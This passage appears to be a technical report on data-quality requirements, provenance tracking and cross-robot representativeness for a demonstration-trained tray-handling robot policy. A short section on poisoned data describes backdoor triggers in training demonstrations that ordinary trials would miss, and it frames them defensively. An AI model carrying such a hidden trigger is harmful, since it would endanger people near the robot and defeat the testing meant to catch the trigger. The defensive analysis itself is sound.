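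*ROBOGATE* (2026), which describes a method for finding a policy's failures before deployment, uses eight parameters for pick-and-place tasks. They include mass, off-centre load, the number of obstacles and friction, but not lighting or people. Friction matters for trays too, because an oily rim slips. The company can't measure friction for every tray, so it excludes wet or oily trays from the operating domain.

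*Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a format that includes such lines. Its tables mark each condition as included or excluded, and give its expected distribution and, where possible, the sensor that supplies it. Any condition missing from the table is assumed to be irrelevant, and the developer must check that assumption. Wall colour is missing from the company's table. Testing the robot in the six test rooms partly checks the assumption, because they differ from the four training rooms in many unlisted ways at once. If the robot did worse there, the company would still have to find out which difference mattered.

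### Nominal, edge and out-of-domain cases

The aviation industry has developed a vocabulary for sorting data by its position relative to the ODD. Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023), in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, set it out for the standard that became the draft ED-324. According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation on that draft, its first issue covers only supervised models that do not learn in service. A policy fine-tuned on demonstrations can fit that description. Applied to the tray robot, the categories are:

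- Nominal data lies inside the ODD and away from its limits, such as a 2.5 kg tray at 600 lux with nobody nearby.
- An edge case has exactly one parameter at its limit, such as the same tray loaded to 5 kg.
- A corner case has two or more parameters at their limits, such as a 5 kg tray in the dimmest permitted light. Some corners are infeasible. In the paper's aircraft example, no take-off happens at 15,000 feet because no runway is that high.
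- An outlier lies outside the ODD, such as a 6 kg tray.
- An inlier is bad data that an error has moved inside the ODD. If someone enters an 8 mm camera offset as 0.8, thinking in centimetres, the record shows a well-aligned camera.
- A novelty is within range on every listed parameter but should have been outside, because the list lacks a parameter. An oily tray was a novelty until the company added its exclusion.

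The company generally treats the outermost levels as edges. Zero clutter is an outermost level, but the company counts it as nominal because it makes the task easier. Clear plastic is an edge because the cameras capture it least clearly.

The policy has to work on edge cases, feasible corners and unseen nominal data. A separate mechanism has to keep outliers away from it. A light sensor can do this before the arm moves, but the robot can detect that a tray is too heavy only when it starts to lift, so it must be able to put the tray back. If a person comes closer than 1 m, a separate safety function has to stop the arm. Novelties are the hardest to handle. Kaakai and colleagues point out that monitoring may not detect them, because a feature the system could measure would already have been on the list.

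### Why a list of scenarios is not enough

Developers of self-driving cars usually build an ODD from scenarios, such as a cyclist crossing a junction in the rain. Kaakai and colleagues do not adopt the automotive guidance directly, mostly because of aviation's regulations, stricter assurance requirements and existing engineering standards, none of which bind a robot maker.

A better reason for using a table here is that the policy learns from recordings. From "A colleague walks past while the robot takes a tray", the operators can't tell how bright the room should be or how much the tray should weigh, so two teams could record that scenario many times and produce data with little in common. With the table, every recording has ten values, and anyone can count how many recordings fall in each level. Calculating how much of the whole grid the recordings cover is a separate task.

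The table doesn't record the order of events. It has the same value for a person who stands 1.2 m away throughout and a person who steps in to 1.2 m just as the gripper closes. The company therefore also keeps a short list of scenarios for its trials. The two traditions overlap, since Werner and colleagues adapted their table from ISO 34503, a road-vehicle standard.

### What makes a demonstrated action correct

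A label for the runway detector was accurate if it lay within two pixels of the true corner. In a demonstration, the label for each image is whatever the operator did next, perhaps a command to move the gripper 4 mm to the left. No surveyor can establish whether 4 mm was right. Passing a loose toolbox on either side may be equally good. Write *A*(*o*, *l*) for the set of acceptable actions given an observation *o* and an instruction *l*. The demonstrated action *a* is accurate if

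*a* ∈ *A*(*o*, *l*),

but nobody has a complete description of *A*.

The recorded command may also differ from what the operator intended. *How to Train Your Robots?* (2025) treats the control device as a filter between the person's intention and the data, with its own biases. It estimates data quality through consistency, by finding the *K* recorded moments with the most similar robot positions and measuring how much their actions vary. One way to write this is

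*V* = (1/*K*) Σ ‖*a*ⱼ − *ā*‖²,

where *ā* is the average action. Low variance makes the behaviour easier to imitate, but it isn't accuracy. If half the operators pass 5 cm to the left of the toolbox and half 5 cm to the right, *V* is 25 cm² although everyone acted correctly. If they all scrape the same shelf upright, *V* is close to zero. The average of the two good routes would take the arm straight into the toolbox.

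The easiest substitute for *A* is the task outcome, which counts every action as correct if the tray arrives. The data set in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) shows how much this can miss. It contains 5,000 runs by a policy working near objects the robot should avoid. The policy completed the task in 1,324 runs, but 88.6% of all runs contained at least one safety violation, leaving 570 safe runs. Even if all 570 safe runs succeeded, the other 754 successful runs, or 57%, contained a violation. This is an extreme case, because the researchers deliberately enriched the data with unsafe interactions and did not tell the policy what to avoid. Careful human operators should do much better, but success labels alone would not show whether they did.

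Task failure is an equally poor guide to whether an operator acted correctly. An operator who stops because a colleague reaches into the rack has failed the task but acted correctly. *SafeCasa* (2026), a data set of simulated household tasks, therefore covers all four combinations of success or failure with safe or unsafe behaviour, and its human coders label both task outcome and safety.

A robot can also succeed at a task while moving clumsily. In *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026), the Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team found that policies trained on demonstrations with detours reproduced about 90% of the extra path length. For the tray robot, a longer path could mean more time with a loaded arm near people.

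Motion limits can catch some of these problems as they occur. In *MANIGUARD* (2026), a monitor checks each step against written safety rules, and the released collection contains 8,000 demonstrations, all successful and safe. *OopsieVerse* (2026) simulates damage to objects as a loss of "health", and one of its filters removes any episode in which an object's health falls below 95.

There is some evidence that constraints on demonstrations affect what a policy does around people. *MobileH2R* (2025) used generated demonstrations to train mobile robots to take objects from people. When the demonstrations no longer avoided future obstacles, the policy's rate of contact with people rose from 10.9% to 16.1%, while its success rate fell by only 4.0%. Without constraints on the robot's final position, contact rose to 19.8% and success fell by 8.0%. A team that measured only success would have missed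 the increase in contact, which is the more important effect.

However, limits work only on quantities the robot records. In Maniformer's door-opening example, peak contact force was 120.5 N when the robot followed position commands stiffly and 34.6 N when it yielded to contact. Video alone might not show that difference. The robot could also stay within its limits and still deliver the wrong tray.

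An experienced reviewer could judge the demonstrations by watching them. If each contains 40 seconds of arm movement, watching all 3,000 takes about 33 hours, which is practical for the company's own data but not for a large pool. However, the reviewer's judgments may be inconsistent. Shahbeigi and Hawkins (2025), in *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, cite an experiment in which people labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart, and matched their earlier labels only 81% of the time. Judging whether an arm came "too close" to someone seems no easier. A reviewer may also approve a demonstration that a robot can't repeat reliably. *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience* (2025) gives the example of gripping a spoon by the edge of its head, which can work for the operator but is prone to slipping when the robot imitates it.

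The company combines the three methods because they miss different things. Software checks the motion limits at every moment, each episode has an outcome label, and reviewers examine a random sample and anything unusual. An action is accepted if none of these checks gives a reason to reject it. This is a weaker standard than being within two pixels of a surveyed corner, and the company should say so.

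### Eight data quality requirements

These requirements apply to the demonstrations and trials that the company controls. The pooled pretraining data needs separate treatment.

- DQR-1, origin. Each demonstration shall have a record of its operator, room, date, robot, software version and calibration file. Pass: all 3,000 records are complete, and a reviewer can retrieve the original files for each of 100 randomly chosen demonstrations.
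- DQR-2, measurement. Images, joint readings and commands shall describe the same moment and the same physical position. Pass: their timestamps differ by no more than 20 ms, and at the start of every session each joint reads within 0.2° of its reference value in a fixed test position.
- DQR-3, information. The recording shall contain what the operator needed to choose each action. Pass: operators see only the robot's camera images, and in at least 190 of 200 sampled demonstrations a reviewer, watching only until the arm sets off, can identify the right tray and the obstacles to avoid.
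- DQR-4, outcome and instruction. The written instruction and the outcome label shall match what happened. Pass: two reviewers together find no more than three errors in 300 randomly chosen demonstrations.
- DQR-5, motion. No accepted demonstration shall contain an unsafe movement. Pass: software finds no gripper speed above 0.5 m/s, or above 0.25 m/s with a person within 1.5 m; no tray tilt above 10°; no contact force above 40 N; and no contact except between the gripper, tray, shelf and bench. Operators replace any demonstration that fails.
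- DQR-6, completeness. The data shall include every level of every parameter. Pass: each of the 50 levels appears in at least 150 demonstrations, from at least three operators and two rooms, and in at least 30 trials.
- DQR-7, representativeness. The data shall resemble ordinary work. Pass: the company logs at least 95% of tray movements over ten working days, at least 98% of those lie inside the ODD, and no level's share of the demonstrations or trials differs from its share of the log by more than 20 percentage points.
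- DQR-8, independence. The trials shall take place in rooms that the training data does not contain. Pass: the two lists of rooms have no entry in common, and the company fixes the policy before the first trial.

Some of the numbers follow from others. Three errors in 300 give 95% confidence that the true error rate is below about 2.6%. DQR-7 has a 20-point tolerance because DQR-6 reserves 5% of the data for each level. Even if nearly all ordinary work fell in one level, that level could have at most 80% of the data, so a tighter tolerance could make the two requirements impossible to meet together.

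DQR-2 may be stricter than training requires. In the Maniformer experiments, a robot with miscalibrated joints failed all 30 trials, but miscalibrated training data did less harm if some of the data matched the robot in use. A policy trained on 100 demonstrations succeeded in 63.3% of trials when all of them matched, 66.7% when 25 matched, and 26.7% when none did. The company could therefore relax the rule for part of its training data, but not for the robot in use. It applies the same rule to both because the check is quick.

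The same team's work shows why DQR-3 has two parts. A robot had to pick up a block that started outside its view, using whichever arm was nearer. When operators stood in the room and could see the block, the resulting policy chose the correct arm 50% of the time, no better than chance. When operators were restricted to the robot's view but already knew where the block was, the policy chose correctly 53% of the time. When they made the robot lean over and look first, the policy chose correctly in all 30 trials.

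A rule that rejected long paths could have deleted those useful movements made for looking. *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (2026) also notes that earlier research linking path length and jerkiness to policy success tested only relatively simple tasks. The company sends long or jerky demonstrations to a reviewer instead of rejecting them automatically.

### Faults in a first draft

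Shahbeigi and Hawkins want safety requirements to be unambiguous and testable, but they find that AMLAS gives no detailed method for writing them. It is easy to write a requirement that any data set would meet. "Lighting shall be representative of a typical workshop" is one, because it specifies no range, instrument or tolerance. Numerical requirements can have the same flaw. If DQR-7 compared the trials with the log only after weighting the trials to match the log, the comparison would automatically succeed, provided that the trials included every level. A useful check is to ask the requirement's author to describe a data set that would fail it.

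Another mistake is to list a parameter that nobody can determine from the recordings. The robot's cameras face the rack, so a colleague standing behind the robot never appears in them. "People present" became usable only when the company started saving the laser scanner's readings with each demonstration. Some conditions have no sensor, as Werner and colleagues acknowledge, yet still belong in the ODD. If a tray is oily, the operator has to note it at the time. Recordings from elsewhere may lack such notes. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* used newly collected data because no known manipulation data set had enough information to label individual moments reliably as safe or unsafe.

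The third fault is to copy the ranges from data the company already holds. If lighting in the four training rooms ran from 300 to 900 lux, an ODD with the same limits would omit winter evenings in the workshop, when the company measured 180 lux. In *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) have developers set operational boundaries during research and design, before data collection. Werner and colleagues allow developers to use existing data to identify new parameters, but not to generate the ODD from that data alone.

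A company may still narrow the ODD because it lacks data. In their take-off example, Kaakai and colleagues exclude altitudes below sea level from the model's ODD for that reason, although the larger component containing the model must still handle them. The tray company could likewise limit the policy to 300 lux and above, as long as it records the restriction and the robot does not start in dimmer light.

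## Tracking the origin and versions of pooled demonstration data

The tray company can trace each of its 3,000 demonstrations to an operator, a room and a calibration file, but it can't do this for the pooled data its outside developer used for pretraining. Many laboratories recorded that data for their own research, and other people have since converted, filtered and copied it. EASA still expects traceability for data from outside the applicant's organisation, though it relaxes the rule on where the trace must begin.

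### What the pools contain

Open X-Embodiment, first released in 2023, combines recordings that laboratories had already made. In *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) report that it contains about one million demonstrations from 21 institutions and 22 embodiments. *10 Open Challenges Steering the Future of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes it as a union of around 70 smaller data sets. Nobody designed those data sets to be combined, so their cameras, commands and labels differ. DROID is more uniform because its collectors all used the same type of arm, a Franka, though they worked in many buildings.

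Individuals now contribute data too, often in LeRobot, an open format from Hugging Face, which hosts models and data sets. *MolmoAct2* (2026) drew on 1,222 public LeRobot data sets from 377 users of one family of low-cost arms. *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation* (2026) introduced ABC-130K, which covers 195 tasks on a single two-armed platform.

The largest collections belong to single organisations and are mostly private. *AIRoA MoMa* (Takanami, Khrapchenkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI Robot Association in Japan recorded 80,809 hours of data with 56 Toyota robots at eight sites and released 5,025 of those hours. *From Foundation to Application* (2026) reports that the developers of LingBot-VLA 2.0 collected about 90,000 hours from 20 embodiments. Guo, Jin and colleagues (2026) used more than 100,000 hours in *Xiaomi-Robotics-1*.

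| Public collection | Where it came from | Episodes | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open X-Embodiment | 21 institutions, 22 embodiments | About 1 million | Not reported |
| DROID | Franka arms in 564 scenes | About 76,000 | 350 |
| MolmoAct2's community set | 377 users | 38,059 | About 184 |
| ABC-130K | One two-armed platform | 134,806 | 3,553 |
| AIRoA MoMa 5k | 44 robots at five sites | 1,184,259 | 5,025 |

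Episode counts are a poor measure of dataset size. AIRoA MoMa 5k has nearly nine times as many episodes as ABC-130K but only 1.4 times the hours, because each AIRoA MoMa 5k episode is one step of a task, such as grasping a bottle.

A collection's name doesn't identify its contents either. *VLA-Δ* (2026) describes DROID as roughly 350 hours, yet lists 511.7 hours of it in its own training data. *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) gives DROID about 95,000 demonstrations and 500 hours. Either these teams had a different copy from the one usually described, which might include failed attempts, or they counted time differently. An assessor who reads only "pretrained on DROID" cannot tell which recordings the policy learned from.

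### What a record has to hold

To trace a demonstration, an assessor needs to know what produced each number in it and what has been done to that number since. The table lists the necessary fields and compares two cases against them: AIRoA MoMa 5k, as its paper documents it, and LeRobot's standard metadata files, as *RADAR* (2026) describes them.

| Field | Why an assessor needs it | AIRoA MoMa 5k | LeRobot's standard files |
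|---|---|---|---|
| Robot and gripper version | The same command can move two versions differently | Robot identifier, no gripper version | Robot type at most |
| Camera calibration | Relates positions in the image to positions of the arm | Not listed | No |
| Control frequency | Fixes how long each action lasts | 10 Hz, with the original sensor rates | Frame rate |
| Action convention | Gives the units, axes and signs of commands | Documented, in three forms | Names and sizes of the numbers, not always their meaning |
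| Operator | Links habits and errors to a person | Not listed | No |
| Site | Allows tests at sites absent from training | Yes | No |
| Date | Ties a recording to the hardware and software of the time | Not listed | No |
| Consent | Permits the use of recordings of people | Blurs videos in which software detects people; consent not described | No |
| Licence | Permits use in a product | Stated for the conversion software only | No |
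| Conversions since recording | Makes each operation repeatable | Version tags and released code | Version of the format only |

The association tracks each operator's performance on its dashboards, so it probably knows who made each recording, but a developer who downloads the data doesn't.

Some contributors add fields to the LeRobot format. *Rollout then Recycle* (2026) covers 3,718 robot episodes and labels each with its outcome and with whether a person or a policy was in control. These labels matter because 2,288 of the episodes are failures by policies and only 600 are human demonstrations. The record also names the online repository that holds each policy's model, but that may not be enough to identify the model, since a repository's owner can replace the files.

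A dataset's record is more useful when it states known shortcomings. *HubEgo-100K* (2026), a collection of first-person video for robot learning, was recorded on 56 phone models. According to its documentation, it has no camera calibration, nobody has audited the machine-written labels, and 5.5% of episodes have at least one irregular gap between frames. The catalogue logs these gaps for each episode, so a developer can exclude the affected recordings.

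No common standard specifies which metadata fields to keep. *Replicable Simulation-Based Robot Validation through Provenance* (2026) notes that robotics has few community standards for metadata. Some archives have their own, such as the data report template in *Curate, Connect, Inquire* (2025), in which contributors are asked to describe their sensor calibration and how they checked annotations. A developer who pools collections therefore has to choose a list of fields, apply it to each source and record which fields are missing.

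### Faults that cleaning has found

Teams that prepare pooled data for training regularly discard much of it. *ABot-M0* (2026) started with more than seven million demonstrations from six public collections and discarded about 16%. Some instructions were empty, garbled or mixed languages. Some recordings had only five frames a second, and some action records did not specify whether a number represented movement, rotation or gripper control. The LingBot team discarded 44% of its data, keeping 50,000 of 90,000 hours.

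Each figure depends on the team's own rules, which differ, so neither is a fault rate. LingBot's team removed any episode in which the robot barely moved for more than 95% of the time, though such data is not necessarily wrong. *OpenWAM* (2026) rejects an episode if the arm's recorded motion fails to follow its commands, or if more than 2% of its frames are out of sync with the other signals.

Timing faults are common. A command should precede or coincide with the movement it causes. The Qwen team found the time shift that best aligned commands with movements, then measured how often the two changed in the same direction. In one part of RoboMIND, a collection from several kinds of robot, 81% of episodes failed this check. *EWAM* (2026) found some misalignment between commands and movements in most of the open data sets it inspected, typically because the signals had different sampling rates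 or poorly synchronised clocks. At the tray robot's speed limit of 0.5 m/s, a timing error of 100 ms makes the gripper's recorded position wrong by 5 cm.

Mixed action conventions are harder to detect. According to *REKI* (2026), the same robot can receive joint angles in one data set and gripper movements in another, and one data set had an elbow joint with its sign reversed. Developers often rescale each command *a* using its 1st and 99th percentiles in that data set, *q*₁ and *q*₉₉:

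*z* = 2(*a* − *q*₁)/(*q*₉₉ − *q*₁) − 1.

After rescaling, most values lie between −1 and 1, whatever the original units. A reversed elbow also gives values in that range, so rescaling hides the fault instead of correcting it. To find such problems, the Qwen team calculated the gripper's position from the joint angles and compared it with the recorded position. They found that different data sets used different joint-angle conventions for the same model of robot.

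Where calibration is missing, developers can sometimes estimate it later. *Magic-W0* (2026) does this by fitting a computed outline of the robot to its outline in the video. *Unify Robot Actions in Camera Frame* (2025) recalibrated about 97,000 episodes from 16 data sets, with people correcting the software when it lost track of the arm. These estimates may be good enough for training, but the record should distinguish them from measurements made when the demonstrations were recorded.

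None of these checks will catch a good demonstration paired with the wrong instruction. *Auditing Instruction-Trajectory Mismatches in Multimodal Robot Demonstrations* (Holk, Takanami and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for finding these mismatches. It compares each recording with its 30 nearest neighbours and with the average recording for each task, separately for each camera and for the robot's own signals. It gives more weight to whichever source is least ambiguous, and flags the recording if the combined evidence points to a different task. In one test, the researchers gave wrong instructions to 30% of 2,980 real-robot demonstrations. The method scored 91.8% on F1, which penalises both missed errors and false alarms. When it correctly flagged an error, it proposed the right instruction 97.9% of the time.

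The real error rate in a pool is probably well below 30%, in which case false alarms would make up a larger share of the flags. The method also needs a fixed list of tasks with several recordings of each, whereas community contributors write whatever instructions they like. *OpenGVL* (2025) found the instruction "take out a vial and put it into another pocket", which fits several different movements, and relabelling can't recover which pocket the operator meant.

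Duplicates can make a pool look more varied than it is. More than half of ABot-M0's seven million source demonstrations came from OXE-AugE, which contains synthetic variations on Open X-Embodiment, a data set also in the pool. These copies were deliberate, but they are not new recordings. *RoboJev* (2026), which presents a model trained to judge whether robots had succeeded, warns that its 41 source labels do not represent 41 independent data sets. One of its sources is ArmnetBench, the collection in *Rollout then Recycle*. The publishers of ArmnetBench also released every episode in a second format, with a separate row for each camera. Because the files differ, a developer who collected both versions would need the original episode identifiers to notice the duplication.

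### Freezing and rebuilding the training set

Routine configuration management can prevent many of these problems from getting worse. A developer could work as follows:

1. Copy the source files into controlled storage before cleaning them, and keep the source's revision number, the download date and the licence.
2. Calculate a hash for every file. This is a short fingerprint of the file's contents, and in practice any change to the file produces a different one.
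3. List each excluded episode with the rule, threshold and program version that excluded it.
4. Save the conversion programs and their settings, including the percentiles used for rescaling.
5. Record how often training draws from each collection and task, with any random seeds.
6. Ask someone else to rebuild the training set from the stored sources on a clean machine, and compare the results.
7. Store the hash of the final weights with the identifiers of the data and programs that produced them.

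Copying the data has to come first because online sources change or disappear. RoboJev's developers did not tie their download to a fixed revision of the source, and they acknowledge that this limits how exactly the training inputs can be reconstructed. *Ambient Diffusion Policy* (2026) found that a few otherwise suitable parts of Open X-Embodiment were inaccessible, ambiguously labelled or affected by bugs.

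Even a careful description of the data used may not identify the same data later. For one task, *From Pretraining to Proficiency* (2026) used the first 500 of 4,458 ABC-130K episodes, ordered by identifier, and linked to both the source and the converted data. The source link leads to the current version of the collection, so the first 500 may change if its owners add or remove episodes. A saved list of the 500 identifiers, with hashes, would avoid this problem.

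How the training data is sampled matters as much as which files it contains. Takanami and colleagues drew equally from 75 tasks when they trained their policy. Recovering items that had fallen inside a shelf had 2,222 hours of data, while relocating coffee bottles had 17. Each recorded moment of the bottle task was therefore about 130 times as likely to be selected as one from the shelf task. Another developer could use identical files with different sampling weights and train the policy on a very different mix of data.

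A training set rebuilt from the data record may not match the original byte for byte, because video software can compress the same images differently. The developer can require exact matches for commands and labels and allow small differences in decoded images. Retraining a large model may also give slightly different weights, so the developer should judge the data record by whether it reproduces the training inputs.

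Permission to keep recordings is likely to be a bigger obstacle than storage. AIRoA MoMa 5k takes up 4 TiB, and at the same rate 50,000 hours would need about 40 TiB. But a licence may forbid keeping a copy, or a person in a video may withdraw consent. The developer would then have to delete the recording, keep its identifier and hash, and accept that nobody can fully rebuild the training set.

### Starting the trace after the original recording

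EASA lets an applicant using outside data, whether open-source or bought under contract, treat a later stage of the pipeline as the data's origin if the applicant explains how others managed the data before that stage.

Suppose the tray robot's developer used 20,000 demonstrations from a laboratory that has since closed. The only surviving copy is a converted one, downloaded in March 2025. The developer could declare that copy the origin and then prove which episodes it removed, how it rescaled the data and that nobody altered the files afterwards. As evidence of the earlier history, it might have a published paper, an old conversion script and the results of its own checks.

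This leaves several things unproved. The laboratory may have deleted failed attempts before uploading the data. The "action" column may hold the positions the arm reached instead of the commands the operator sent. Someone may have bumped a camera between sessions, and the people in the videos may never have agreed to commercial use. The developer's checks could expose a bumped camera or a mislabelled column, but they can't recover deleted attempts or establish consent.

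How much missing origin records matter depends on what the applicant claims. A missing operator's name is a minor gap if the pooled data only gave the policy a useful start and the safety case relies on trials with the tray robot. But if the applicant counts pooled recordings towards completeness, for instance to show that the policy was trained on clear plastic trays, it has to show that those recordings contain what their labels describe.

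The allowance also assumes that the applicant has the data, but the tray company has only the weights. EASA has a separate objective, RU-01, for incorporating a model that someone else trained. The applicant must assess whether the old and new uses and operating domains are compatible, whether performance is adequate and whether suitable technical documentation exists. EASA also expects applicants to describe how they initialise a model, but the company would still have to make these assessments if it described the weights as a starting point for its own training.

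Even good documentation can be insufficient to trace a policy back to its training data. Takanami and colleagues released their policy's weights and training code but not the 15,952 hours of data behind them. They describe the training run as reproducible "at the recipe level, not the data level". A company using such a policy would need a contract that lets it, or an assessor, inspect the developer's archive and watch a rebuild.

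### Changes that reopen the evidence

The Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British professional network, says in the sixth principle of its *Data Safety Guidance* (2026) that an organisation must maintain its data safety measures whenever it changes, redeploys or repurposes a system. For a learned policy, the main question is whether the change affects the data record or the robot's behaviour.

If someone discovers after training that 400 pooled demonstrations have the wrong instructions, the tray company's 600 trial results are still valid because the policy it tested has not changed. But the company needs to revise its argument that the training data was accurate. It should also log the problem, identify the affected tasks and consider running more trials of them. Correcting the files won't remove the error's effect on the existing weights.

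If the developer corrects the instructions and retrains, the company has a new policy. Nobody can predict from the 400 corrections which movements will change, so the old trials no longer show how often the robot succeeds. The same applies if the developer retrains on the same files with new sampling weights, or if the company adds demonstrations and fine-tunes again. Compressing the existing policy's weights to run on a smaller computer changes the policy less. In that case, the company can first compare the two versions' outputs on recorded inputs, then repeat trials in situations where the outputs differ and at the edges of the ODD.

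Rescaling settings are easy to overlook because they often sit in a separate file. For example, if the policy outputs 0.5 and the saved percentiles for sideways movement are −10 mm and 10 mm, the robot moves 5 mm. If an update recalculates the percentiles as −12 mm and 12 mm, the same output moves the robot 6 mm, even though the weights haven't changed. The company should treat the settings file as part of the policy and re-examine the performance evidence whenever the file changes.

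A correction to a contributor's address requires only a new entry in the record. A licence change may stop the company from selling the robot, but it does not affect the trial results.

### Poisoned data

An attacker could also alter demonstrations. Li and colleagues describe attacks in which a policy behaves normally until a trigger appears, such as a particular object in view or a particular arm position. Ordinary trials would probably miss such an attack because they wouldn't include the trigger. EASA asks organisations to assess the risk of unauthorised changes to training, validation and test data, and to protect data from corruption during storage and transfer.

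SCSC defines integrity as data that is "correct, true and unaltered". Hashes help only to show that data is unaltered, and only from the moment the developer calculates them. They won't reveal that a contributor poisoned a demonstration before uploading it. The developer also needs to know who supplied each recording, limit who can change the archive, and inspect unknown contributors' data before using it. This is laborious for a community pool with hundreds of contributors, and a developer who can't do it may have to leave out some of the data.

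## Showing that data from other robots represents this robot

Even if the developer could trace every pooled demonstration to its source, most of the pool would show other robots' arms, filmed by other cameras in other rooms. EASA's definition of representativeness requires the data's "key characteristics" to match the inputs in operation. The tray robot's inputs are images from its own cameras, readings from its own joints and instructions about trays.

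The applicant has some freedom in choosing the key characteristics to compare. The policy's inputs include the camera view and the state of the arm, which would differ from this robot's in nearly every pooled recording. If the applicant compared only lighting and object weight, the pool might match the workshop well, but that match would be little evidence that the pooled data represents this robot.

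### Resemblance, benefit and harm

Developers usually defend pooled data by pointing out that it makes policies better. That may be true, but it is a different claim from representativeness. Write *p*(*o*, *l*) for the distribution of observations and instructions that the tray robot will receive in service, and *q*(*o*, *l*) for the distribution in the training data. An applicant might claim any of the following:

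- Resemblance: *q* is close to *p*.
- Benefit: the policy succeeds more often on the tray robot than it would have without the pooled data.
- No harm: in no condition that matters does the pooled data make a dangerous failure more likely.

Read literally, the requirement is only that the data resemble this robot's data. A pool of tabletop recordings could fail that test, yet training on it could still make the policy grip rims more reliably. Pooled data could also raise average success from 85% to 92% while making the arm knock more parts off the rack when the shelf is high.

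EASA defines generalisation as good performance on unseen data from the same distribution as the training data. A policy that does well on held-out pooled demonstrations has therefore generalised across the pool's mix of robots, but this is little evidence of how well it will perform on the tray robot.

### What pooled data has done for particular robots

The first large test came with the release of Open X-Embodiment. O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues (2023), in *Open X-Embodiment*, trained two existing designs on data from nine kinds of arm and ran 3,600 trials on six robots. RT-1-X had 35 million parameters and RT-2-X had 55 billion. On five small data sets, RT-1-X beat the original laboratory's own method in four cases, and its mean success rate was 50% higher. Where a robot already had plenty of data, the results were less flattering:

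| Robot and location | RT-1, that robot's data only | RT-1-X, pooled data | RT-2-X, pooled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| WidowX, Stanford | 40% | 27% | 50% |
| WidowX, Berkeley | 30% | 27% | 30% |
| Google robot | 92% | 73% | 91% |

Adding other robots' data lowered the small model's success rate on the Google robot by 19 percentage points. The large model did about as well on those tasks with the added data as without it, and it gained new skills. On tasks that appeared only in the WidowX data, the Google robot succeeded 75.8% of the time with pooled training and 27.3% without it. Removing the WidowX data from the pool lowered success to 42.8%, which is good evidence that the skills came from that data.

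These policies are old now, but the design of the experiment still matters because the pool contained data from every robot tested. The results therefore don't show how well the policies would work on a robot outside the pool. O'Neill and colleagues also offer no criterion for predicting when transfer will occur.

*OpenVLA* (2024) had less success with varied data. Its developers gave DROID, the large collection of Franka recordings, 10% of the training mixture. The model's accuracy in predicting DROID's actions stayed low, so they removed DROID for the final third of training to protect the finished policy. They suspected that DROID needed a larger share or a larger model. *FAST* (2025) later trained on DROID alone, keeping the 75,000 successful episodes and dropping idle moments, and reported that this worked well. This suggests that the recordings themselves were usable, and that whether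 a collection helps depends partly on the model and the rest of the mixture.

π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence, shows how far benefit and resemblance can separate. The developers wanted a mobile robot to tidy homes it had never entered. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey, puts the number of homes in its training data at about 100. According to Physical Intelligence's own 2025 paper, 97.6% of the examples in the first phase of training came from sources other than mobile robots doing household tasks, chiefly other robots and the web. No literal reading of representativeness would accept a mixture with 2.4% of the relevant kind of data. Yet the robot could clean kitchens and bedrooms in new homes, and it did worse when the developers left out the data from other robots.

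Toyota Research Institute ran a more careful comparison in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025). It compared policies pretrained on about 1,700 hours of data and then fine-tuned on individual tasks with policies trained from scratch on a single task. The people running the real-robot trials did not know which policy was in control. The pretrained policies generally did better, particularly when conditions changed, and needed several times less data to learn a new task. Without fine-tuning, their advantage was inconsistent. The pretraining data included data from Toyota's own robots, so the study is stronger evidence for pretraining in general than for transfer from other robots.

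In *EgoX* (2026), one of the newest studies, pretraining on data from people and several robots raised average task progress from 0.63 to 0.80 across 13 combinations of task and robot. The same difficulty applies here, because the best mixture also contained recordings of the target robot doing other tasks. *Latent Policy Steering* (2026) is stricter because it excluded the target robot, a Franka arm, from pretraining. With only 50 Franka demonstrations, its method improved both tested policies on every task in a simulated benchmark. However, the paper compared policies with and without the whole method, so the gain cannot be attributed to the pooled data alone.

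Other recent papers are less encouraging. *Cross-Embodiment Transfer via Behavior-Aligned Representations* (2026) describes earlier results in manipulation as mixed. *Cross-Embodiment Offline Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Robot Datasets* (2026) found that pooling data across robots did no harm when the recordings came from experts, but hurt performance on some robots when most of the attempts were poor and the robots' bodies were diverse. Those policies learned from recorded attempts with scores, so the finding may not apply exactly to imitation learning. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) reports that almost all tests of policies designed to account for a robot's body have been in simulation.

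After fine-tuning on 10 to 150 demonstrations per task, *OpenVLA* did best on varied tasks with several objects and instructions, but a policy trained from scratch matched or beat it on narrow tasks with one instruction. Moving trays between a rack and a bench is closer to the narrow kind, so a tray company can't assume that the pooled data helped at all.

### When the background gives away the task

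Pooling data can also teach a policy to recognise which laboratory it is in. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) examined 27 data sets from Open X-Embodiment. When the images were plotted by visual similarity, the data sets formed separate clusters with very little overlap. Each laboratory had its own table, camera angle and short list of tasks.

If every recording with a certain background shows a robot picking up a drinks can, a policy can predict the action from the background without using the instruction. Xing and colleagues call this shortcut learning. In a simulator, they instructed three policies trained on Open X-Embodiment to put a spoon on a towel, a task from the WidowX data. All three consistently tried to pick up a Coke can, a task found only in the Google robot's data.

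The researchers give a formula for the strength of the false connection. Let *u* be what should determine the action, such as the instruction, and *v* something irrelevant, such as the camera angle. For two equally sized data sets with no tasks or camera angles in common, and no link between *u* and *v* inside either one, the normalised mutual information is

*Ī*(*u*, *v*) = 4/(*C* + 4),

where *C* adds up the variety (the entropy, in bits) of *u* and *v* within each data set. If each laboratory has one task and one camera angle, *C* is 0 and *Ī* is 1, so the angle reveals the task perfectly. With four equally common tasks and four equally common angles in each laboratory, every entropy is 2 bits, *C* is 8 and *Ī* falls to 1/3.

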